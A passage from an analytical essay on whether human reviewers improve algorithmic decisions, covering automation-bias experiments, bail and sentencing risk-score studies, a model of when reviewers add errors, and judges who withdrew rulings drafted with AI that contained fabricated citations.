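Pilots have experience that students lack, but it may offer limited protection. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false message about an engine fire. Researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. A benefits official could likewise sincerely tell an auditor that a score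 alone is never enough to refuse a claim, yet refuse claims on that basis.

In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs. Neither kind of error changed significantly when a second person was added, when students were told they must verify the aid's directions, or when the word "Verify" was displayed beside the directions. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. On this evidence, the awareness that the AI Act requires of overseers may help an official resist a wrong recommendation but not notice a problem the software did not flag.

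### Second-guessing a risk score

The students in the simulator could find the right answer by looking at a gauge. A person reviewing a risk score can't look up the answer, because no one yet knows whether the defendant will return to court. Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen studied this harder task.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 online workers to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Each worker assessed 25 real defendants whose outcomes were known because courts had released them. Some workers also saw an algorithm's estimates. If an estimate of at least 50 percent counts as predicting a missed court date or an arrest, workers without the algorithm wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of the defendants who had neither. Workers who saw its estimates wrongly flagged 14.8 percent, and the algorithm alone wrongly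 flagged 10.1 percent. Seeing the estimates therefore helped, but workers improved less than 40 percent as much as they would have by copying them.

The workers were also poor judges of their own performance and the algorithm's. Those who felt more confident did slightly worse, and the workers' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases. This is partly excusable, because no one told them how the cases had ended.

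Workers raised the algorithm's estimate more often for Black defendants (30 percent of the time) than for white ones (22 percent). This seems to be partly because they reacted to prior convictions, which the algorithm had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, then tested whether presenting the advice differently would help. They gave 1,156 people 40 bail cases each and 732 people 40 loan applications each. They scored every estimate from 0 to 1, as one minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Someone who gives a defendant a 30 percent chance of trouble scores 0.91 if there is none and 0.51 if there is.

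| What people saw | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The case only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The case and the algorithm's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The case, then the algorithm's estimate after giving their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The case and the algorithm's estimate, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People did best when they gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, but they still did worse than the algorithm. Explaining the algorithm's estimate was no better than showing it without an explanation. Telling people the outcome of each case made them less accurate, although it should have solved the problem in the first experiment. After seeing that each defendant either caused trouble or did not, many moved their estimates towards 0 or 100 percent. People could not tell how accurate the algorithm was in any of the conditions, and in three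 of the bail conditions they relied on it less when its estimates were better.

Both experiments used members of the public, and judges may behave differently. A more important limitation is that participants saw the same few facts that the algorithm used, plus the defendant's race and gender in the bail cases. They could improve on its estimate only by interpreting those facts better. A judge might also learn that the defendant missed court because he was in hospital, and neither experiment tested whether people use such information well.

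Scores may also change how much weight people give to risk. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk on these experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that participants who saw risk scores became more averse to risk. A judge who reacted the same way might detain more people without thinking any of them more dangerous.

### Whose advice people follow

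Other experiments suggest that people do not defer to machines more than to human experts. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, researchers gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka, who compared having an aid with having none, because people may follow bad advice from an algorithm and from a human expert equally readily.

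The second of these experiments also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. Researchers call this selective adherence. It would be hard to detect from an office's overall figures, because an official who questioned unfavourable scores for most claimants but accepted them for one minority might still override the software at a seemingly acceptable rate.

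*'Just like I thought'* (2023) concludes that officials who deal directly with the public trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. These officials would therefore be least suspicious of a wrong recommendation when they had made the same mistake themselves.

Professional experience can also make people too dismissive of algorithmic advice. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises experiments on forecasting. In one, 70 national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 laypeople did, and the professionals heavily discounted any advice they received. In another, with 671 participants, people could have made more accurate estimates by relying on algorithms more. An office that recruits experienced reviewers to prevent blind acceptance may therefore get too many overrides.

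A reviewer's independent judgment matters more when the tool is poor. *(De)Noise* (2024) describes a pilot in which people predicted reoffending with advice from a tool that was only 58 percent accurate. In a fair number of cases, they started with the right answer but changed it after seeing wrong advice.

### Together, or the better one alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems.

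On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. They describe a research team that used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

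The relevant comparison depends on what the law already requires. If a judge must decide in any case, a court considering buying a risk tool should ask whether judges do better with it than without it, and the average result is encouraging. If an office has working software and is considering adding a reviewer, it should ask whether the software and reviewer together do better than the software alone. The average result for that comparison is discouraging, at least when the software is better than the reviewer.

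Results varied greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of the variation. Explanations, statements of the AI's confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better. The researchers also excluded tasks that people or AI could not do alone, which leaves out some cases where one might most need the other.

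### Checking a document instead of a score

Most of this evidence concerns scores, labels and forecasts. About 85 percent of the results Vaccaro and colleagues collected came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. Officials and lawyers now also check text written by language models, where errors take a different form.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies the distinction between errors of commission and omission to legal drafting. An invented citation or a misquoted source is an error of commission, and a reviewer can find it by looking up the source. If the draft omits a controlling precedent or an important fact, nothing in the text points to the gap. According to the paper, the reviewer can find it only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save. This slightly overstates the problem, since a reviewer who already knows the case, or hears from the other side's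 lawyer, may notice what is missing. But an official who sees only the draft has much the same problem as Skitka's students had with an unannounced event, except that the students had gauges they could check.

Fluent writing can keep readers from noticing errors in the text. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an attempt to have language models pass the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on public procurement disputes. The models' rulings cited laws that do not exist and applied real ones to irrelevant points, yet at first glance they looked legally valid, even to the exam jury. Newer models may make such mistakes less often, but that would not make the remaining ones easier to notice.

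Neither the jury's reaction nor the argument about omissions, which rests on reasoning about the task, measures how many errors a reviewer would catch in an ordinary working day. The catch rates from experiments with risk scores may not apply to drafts.

### How a careful reviewer can add errors

Suppose a benefits office's software gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 percent of these errors but wrongly overturns 3 percent of the 950 correct outputs. The reviewer therefore fixes 20 errors and introduces 28.5 new ones, raising the total from 50 to 58.5. Yet the reviewer doesn't look negligent, because they agree with the software about 95 percent of the time and regularly find real mistakes.

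The general condition takes three quantities:

- *p* is the machine's error rate.
- *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns.

Before review, the error rate is *p*. Afterwards, the uncorrected errors, *p*(1 − *d*), remain, and the reviewer has added new ones at a rate of (1 − *p*)*f*. The total is lower than *p* only if

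*pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer introduces one. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct, but in the example only 41 percent are.

In both the hotel and bird experiments, the AI was wrong 27 times in 100. With birds, errors fell to 10 in 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. With hotel reviews, errors rose to 31 in 100, so people must have overturned at least four correct answers, plus one more for every error they corrected.

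More accurate software makes the condition harder to meet. Dividing both sides by *pf* gives *d*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. At an error rate of 5 percent, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The table holds the reviewer's *d* at 40 percent and *f* at 3 percent and changes only the software.

| Machine errors per 1,000 cases | Errors after review | Share of errors the reviewer would have to correct to break even |
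|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | 12% |
| 100 | 87 | 27% |
| 50 | 58.5 | 57% |
| 20 | 41.4 | Impossible |
| 10 | 35.7 | Impossible |

As the software improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly overturn. Once the software errs in fewer than about 2.9 percent of cases, a reviewer who overturns 3 percent of its correct outputs introduces more errors than they remove, even if they catch every error the software makes. A review requirement that was sensible when an office bought its software could therefore become harmful after a few upgrades, even if the staff work the same way as before.

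Real reviewers' *d* and *f* change. Complacency lowers *d*, but a reviewer who has come to trust the software will probably also overturn fewer correct outputs. A reviewer who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero and leaves the 50 errors in place. On accuracy alone, this reviewer does better than the conscientious one in the example.

An office can't tell which kind of reviewer it has by counting the errors that reviewer catches. If it tests officials on old files, as Green's approach would require, the files should include plenty of sound decisions, and the office should count how many of those the officials wrongly change.

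The calculation also assumes that people agree on what an error is. If a judge reversed GPT-4o's ruling out of sympathy for the remorseful defendant in Posner and Saran's experiment, a formalist would say the judge had overturned a correct ruling, while a legal realist might say the judge had corrected an error.

### When one mistake is worse than another

A simple count of errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the office sends the reviewer only recommended refusals, again with 50 wrong in every 1,000, and regards a wrongful refusal as twice as harmful as a wrongful payment. Before review, the harm is 50 × 2 = 100 units. After review, 30 wrongful refusals remain and the reviewer has added 28.5 wrongful payments, so the harm is 30 × 2 + 28.5 = 88.5 units. Review now reduces the harm, although it raises the number of errors from 50 to 58.5.

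If the same reviewer checks 1,000 recommended payments, 50 of them wrong, review increases the harm instead of reducing it, from 50 units to 87. The reviewer leaves 30 wrongful payments in place and adds 28.5 wrongful refusals, which count double. An office with this reviewer and these priorities should have refusals checked and let payments through unchecked, much as New Zealand's accident compensation agency planned to do.

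In general, the left side of the condition must be multiplied by the harm of the machine errors that the reviewer corrects, and the right side by the harm of the errors that the reviewer introduces. Choosing those weights is a value judgment. For bail, someone would have to decide how many unnecessary nights in jail are as bad as one missed hearing. A single total can also hide who bears the harm. If reviewers raise risk estimates more often for Black defendants, as Green and Chen's participants did, review could reduce errors overall while increasing errors for Black defendants.

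### What a less accurate reviewer can add

A reviewer needs to be right only in the cases where they overrule the machine, so they don't have to be better than it at the whole task.

The easiest way to achieve that is to have information the machine lacks. An official who would be bad at predicting fraud across 1,000 claims can still read the bank statements of the woman who was refused after software counted a loan repayment from her sister as income. Suppose the official overrules the software only when a document plainly contradicts it, and so corrects 10 percent of its 50 errors but overturns only one in 1,000 of its correct outputs. That fixes five cases and spoils about one, leaving 46 errors. This official improves the results despite catching only a quarter as many errors as the reviewer who corrected 40 percent and made the results worse.

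New facts help only if people give them the right weight. A judge might hear that a defendant has a job and treat it as decisive when it barely affects the risk. Field data can show whether judges and child-welfare staff use what they know well enough to improve on risk scores.

A reviewer with no extra facts can still help if their mistakes differ from the machine's. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an official working alone is wrong in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in about five cases, and they will disagree in about 140. The software is right in 95 of those 140, so an official who always insisted on their own answer would double the number of errors. But the office could investigate each disagreement, for example by telephoning the claimant. If the investigations reached the right answer 90 percent of the time, 14 of the 140 cases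 would still be wrong. Including the five shared mistakes, the total would be 19 errors instead of 50.

This works only if the official reaches an answer independently of the software. It also fails if the two make the same mistakes. If all 50 of the software's errors were among the official's 100, the two would disagree only in the 50 cases where only the official was wrong, and the investigations would find none of the software's errors.

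## Do judges and officials improve on risk scores?

Judges and child-welfare staff have years of practice and may have to answer for a bad outcome, so they could do better than the students and online workers in those experiments, or at least make different mistakes.

### Three questions about a risk score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separate three easily confused questions: whether the score predicts what defendants will do, whether it predicts better than judges who work without it, and whether judges decide better once they have it. A score can predict fairly well and still be no better than a judge. It can also predict better than judges without improving their decisions, because they ignore it or override it in the wrong cases.

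Sharkey wanted developers to test algorithms as rigorously as drugs, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also compare algorithm testing to drug trials. Checking a score's predictions against outcomes is like an early safety trial. Comparing the score with judges is like a mid-sized trial against the existing treatment, and giving judges the score and measuring the results is like the large final trial.

The evidence that risk scores predict outcomes is reasonably good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) that New Jersey uses, which reported values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure called the AUC. An AUC of 0.7 means that, given one defendant who later missed court or was rearrested and one who did neither, the tool would rank the first as riskier about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That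 is useful, but a judge could still do much better or much worse than the score.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Comparing a score with judges is much harder because no one learns whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it arises in the New York bail study.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. A judge releases 80 of them, of whom 16 miss court, and detains the other 20. A program that relied on the score would have released all 100. The court's records don't show how many of the 20 detained people would have missed court if released. If they resemble the 80, four would have, and the judge jailed 16 people needlessly. But perhaps the judge detained them because they had talked about leaving the state, which the score does not cover. If 15 of them would have missed court, the judge jailed only five people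 needlessly.

Judges face this problem too. They may hear that a defendant they released committed a crime, but they never find out which detained defendants would have come back to court. They can therefore learn from only one of their two kinds of mistake.

Researchers deal with the missing outcomes in several ways. Some compare lenient judges with strict ones, as in New York. Others assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, an assumption the example shows to be risky. The best way to find out whether a score helps judges is to give it to them in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest.

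### Kentucky's advice to be lenient

Kentucky has used some kind of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation. The state wanted fewer people in jail, so it began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, but the society reports that it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

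Kentucky's judges could already see each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the state began adding recommendations in low- and moderate-risk cases. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, was the first to study the reform. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied it again to find out whether judges respond to a prediction or to the advice attached to it. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, where judges still received no such advice.

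Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50 percent in low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of this increase could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the reform required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjustment for the other 20 percent, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

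Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk, so the score gave judges no real information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this account but do not show judges' motives, and some judges may have read the recommendation as an instruction from the state.

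Lenient bail rose by 50 percent but releases rose by only four percentage points, probably because many defendants pay the bail a judge sets and go home. Dropping bail saves these defendants money but does not change whether they are in jail.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges also overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and that racial disparities in release grew. An audit of the scores would not have found this difference because it arose in the overrides, where judges could treat two defendants with the same score and recommendation differently.

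### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing statewide in the early 2000s to reduce its prison population. The score identifies convicted people whom judges could divert from prison. Judges could ignore the score, and Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that some used it much more than others. The Virginia judges they surveyed were quite divided about risk assessment.

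Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied how the judges' sentences departed from the score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards leniency, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied. The score's influence also declined over the years, contrary to some critics' expectation that judges would rely on software more as they got used to it.

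When a judge overrides a risk score to be lenient to a young defendant, it is hard to say whether the override is a mistake. Young people tend to reoffend more, so a score that predicts reoffending rates them as higher risk. A judge may accept that prediction and still think a 19-year-old is less blameworthy than a 40-year-old. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that if judges had followed the algorithm, the largest change would have been more incarceration of defendants under 23 relative to older ones. The judges' overrides look like errors when measured by reoffending, but they may be justified by what the defendants deserve.

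By the same calculation, following the algorithm might have slightly increased racial disparities, even though judges' departures from it disadvantaged Black defendants. Age may explain this as well. Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white ones, so they would lose more if judges stopped making allowances for youth.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had accepted every recommendation to divert someone from prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This result is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score.

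### Judges who did better and worse than the algorithm

Bail is easier to study than sentencing because judges setting bail have fewer legitimate aims. Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the law lets bail judges consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss court or be arrested again. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

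These judges work in conditions that would worry Sharkey. They usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasts less than five minutes. The defendant appears by video from jail, and a prosecutor almost never attends. The report gives two risk scores, a recommendation, and facts the algorithm ignores, such as homelessness or evidence that the defendant threatens a witness.

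The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. These overrides alone don't show that the judges predicted badly, because a judge might agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest but want to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 83 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. The city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how defendants detained by one judge would have behaved by using outcomes from judges who released nearly everyone with low scores.

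On average, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of these (nearly 70 percent of all the judges) made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges resembled the others in politics and experience. They also overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not have identified them. However, they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

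Judges' performance depended on how they used facts outside the score. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict a good deal. They were also more easily swayed by other people's cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by as much as about 12 percentage points. Stronger judges showed no such reaction. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors, including race, while stronger judges emphasised mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

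Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more precisely than they could identify which judges were good, because the figures for each individual are too uncertain. If a court used similar data to pick its best tenth of judges and let only them override the algorithm, it would pick some who had merely been lucky.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to deciding as they had before. This fits Albright's account of blame, since an opponent's advertisement is unlikely to attack a judge for detaining someone on the algorithm's advice.

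Because all 62 judges were given the algorithm's advice, the study cannot show whether that advice made their decisions better or worse. It does answer Woods's question of whether the software would do better without the judge.

### The Dane County trial

Researchers tested the effect of a score more directly in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a 30-month period between 2017 and 2019 in which judges received the PSA in some cases and not in others. Imai and colleagues describe the procedure in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether a judge received the score. Judges therefore could not choose to see the score only in difficult cases, and the defendants in the two groups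 should have been similar on average.

In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the events that led to the arrest. By law, the judge also had to consider the defendant's ties to the community and the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. In the cases with a score, the judge also saw the PSA's two scores, each on a six-point scale, its warning flag for violence, and a recommendation from a framework like New Jersey's. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The researchers looked only at whether the judge released the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demanded cash bail.

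*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Framework recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
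| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judges agreed with the advice more often when they could see it, so they did pay it some attention. But it seems to have made them harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, so their overall use of cash bail barely changed. Even when they had the score, they departed from the recommendation about a quarter of the time.

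To test whether decisions became more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with selective labels. They considered two kinds of error: releasing someone who then causes trouble, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused none if released on a signature bond. No one can count the second kind directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it occurs in each group, as some invented figures show.

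Suppose judges decide 100 cases without the score and 100 similar cases with it. Without the score, they release 75 people, of whom 60 return to court and 15 do not. With it, they release 74, of whom 61 return and 13 do not. Let *N* be the number in each hundred who would return if released. No one knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judges demand cash bail unnecessarily from *N* − 60 people without the score and *N* − 61 with it. Adding the mistaken releases gives *N* − 45 errors without the score and *N* − 48 with it, so the score prevents three errors whatever *N* is.

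In the real trial, seeing the score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, and the difference was close to zero. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the same result across race and gender. They consider the trial large enough to take seriously, although it could have missed a small benefit.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges with the framework's recommendations alone. This was harder because judges had decided every case. When the framework recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash bail, the researchers could not observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. They therefore calculated the best and worst results the framework could have had, given the data. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the framework made significantly more errors than the judges did, whether or not the judges saw the score. It tended to recommend cash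 bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A language model available in 2024 also did worse than the judges, though far stronger models have since replaced it.

This is good evidence about one tool in one county. The analysis treats cash bail as a prediction of trouble and ignores other conditions that judges can impose, such as drug testing. The design may also have affected the result. The same judges handled cases with and without scores, so their experience with one group could have influenced their decisions in the other. A judge who sees a score in only some cases may also treat it differently from one who sees it in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses the trial's data to simulate how judges' different responses to scores could distort the estimated effect.

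Less rigorous studies are slightly more encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with somewhat less incarceration and reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, because courts often adopt a tool alongside other reforms that could have produced the same change.

### When Allegheny's tool showed the wrong scores

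The most favourable evidence about overrides comes from child welfare. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores families using Allegheny County's records, and staff consider the score alongside what a caller reports about a child.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores on the screen with those the tool should have produced. They found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though nothing on the screen marked those scores as faulty. Skitka's students mostly failed to do this.

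Staff probably caught the wrong scores because they had other evidence. The caller describes what has happened to the child, and staff can look into the family's history themselves. A very low score is plainly suspect if the caller describes a serious injury. This kind of fault may also be unusually easy to catch. A careful reader can notice a wrong score that contradicts the file, but a tool that has learned to overstate the risk posed by poor families may produce scores that look plausible.

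Cheng and colleagues studied racial disparity in the same office and found that staff decisions produced a smaller gap between investigation rates for Black and white children than the tool alone would have. Kentucky's judges had done the opposite. The smaller gap does not prove that staff made better decisions, because they may have spared families needless investigations or missed children in danger. Selective labels make this hard to check, because the county learns less about families it never investigates. Still, the finding is evidence against the view that human discretion always adds prejudice to a neutral score.

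### Why overrides helped in some places and not in others

Dane County's judges did better than the recommendations they received, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than theirs. The results may differ partly because the researchers made the comparison differently. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tests how well the algorithm ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the framework's recommendations unchanged, which also tests where the county drew the line between release and cash bail.

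This can reverse the result. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released, and every error counts equally.

| Who decides | People required to post cash bail | Of these, would have missed court | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Score, with a strict cut-off | 36 | 13 | 30 |
| Score, with the judge's rate of cash bail | 25 | 11 | 23 |

The score ranks people slightly better than the judge, but leads to worse decisions because its cut-off is too strict. Something similar may have happened in Dane County, where the framework recommended cash bail much more often than judges imposed it. If so, the county could get better advice by keeping the score and changing the cut-off. But the judges may instead have been better at predicting, and the published comparison does not show which explanation is right.

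Extra information is another likely reason. Allegheny's staff knew what the caller had alleged, and Dane County's judges had the police account of the arrest. But extra facts made the weaker judges' decisions worse in the mid-Atlantic city, so officials also need to know which facts matter. The stronger judges apparently did, but the study cannot show how they learned it. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to concentrate on the relevant factors, which would be fairly inexpensive to try.

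Time and feedback may matter too. A judge who decides from a report before a five-minute hearing has little chance to discover that an address is out of date. Judges also never learn which detained defendants would have returned to court. A court could tell judges how defendants with similar records behaved after release, although Green and Chen's volunteers became less accurate when they saw the outcome of each case. Whether judges would react the same way is unknown.

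Officials also differ in what they risk by disagreeing with the software. In Kentucky, a judge could avoid public blame by ignoring advice to release someone from jail. A child-welfare worker can face blame for either choice, since an unnecessary investigation harms a family and a child can die if a necessary one is missed. This might make the worker think harder about each case, but no one has tested this by changing only the consequences.

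The studies differ in tool, task, staff and definition of success, so they cannot isolate any of these explanations. More trials would help, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, both to evaluate the tool and to develop ways of improving it. The paper notes that "release" in its data means the judge's decision. A defendant whom the judge orders released may still be held in jail because of another case, and neither the judge nor the score would deserve credit if that person committed no new crime.

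## Can a judge check a ruling that AI has drafted?

The judges in Dane County received scores and a recommendation, then had to work out a ruling themselves. When a language model drafts the whole ruling, the judge instead has to find what is wrong with the draft or missing from it.

Suppose a husband seeking a divorce says he cannot find his wife, so he announces the case in a newspaper. She never sees the notice, the court grants the divorce, and she later asks a judge to reopen the case. Software drafts a ruling against her. The draft lists three places where the husband looked, cites two real cases in which courts accepted a similar search, and concludes that he did enough. Its statements about the facts and the law are all accurate, but it omits that he had her sister's phone number and never called it, which the file shows.

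A judge who distrusts a risk score can ignore it and decide on the rest of the evidence, but nothing in this draft ruling would give a judge reason to distrust it. Some of the checks a judge could make take much more work than others.

| What may be wrong with the draft | How the judge could find out |
|---|---|
| A cited case does not exist | Look it up in a legal database |
| A real case does not support the point | Read the case |
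| A person, quotation or event is not in the record | Compare the draft with the file |
| An important fact or precedent is missing | Read the whole file and research the law again |
| The draft answers the wrong question | Work out the issues before reading it |
| The opposite result has better support | Write out the best argument for the other side |

The first check takes about a minute, while the last three could take hours. Nearly all the known errors in the rulings discussed below fall in the first three rows. These errors are also the easiest to prove. Any losing party might complain that a ruling overlooked a fact, and they may never learn that software wrote the draft. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often AI drafts mislead judges.

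### Two federal judges and a review that did not happen

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers found errors in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes a letter from a defence lawyer, who had found many quotations that were not in the cited decisions. Neals's opinion also reported that judges in three earlier cases had refused to dismiss the lawsuits, when they had dismissed them. These three errors made Neals's refusal look better supported than it was.

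Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and universities. According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later.

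Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether they had used AI. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". Each judge said that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a tool that checks citations, but that staff had mistakenly posted an early draft before any of that review.

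On these accounts, neither chamber used the check it had, so the two cases can't show whether a judge who reads an AI draft carefully will catch its errors. They do suggest how a draft could escape review. A clerk's early draft often has gaps and notes that mark it as unfinished, but text from a language model can look ready to publish before anyone has checked it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the judges themselves signed the rulings, and neither judge's letter explains how that happened if the drafts had not been reviewed.

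Neals had already told his staff not to use generative AI, and he said that the intern broke both that spoken ban and the law school's policy. He has since put the ban in writing, which makes it clearer, but someone still has to notice when a person breaks it. The ban's boundary is also awkward, because Neals exempts common research tools with built-in AI, and the citation checker in each judge's chambers uses AI too. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) quotes critics of the ban who think courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

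Wingate chose a different remedy. A second clerk must now review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print all the cited cases and attach them to the final draft. Skitka's students did no better in pairs than alone, but each pair shared one screen and one aid, whereas Wingate's second clerk works separately. Printing the cases is a simple and rather good idea, because staff will notice when they can't find a case that doesn't exist. But it would not have exposed the 11 extra plaintiffs or the four missing witnesses. To find those, a clerk would have had to compare the order with the case file.

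### The invented case that survived the correction

Wingate replaced his order within days, but the corrected version cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a federal appeals court decision that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same month (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). Wingate did not mention the citation in his letter to the Senate three months later.

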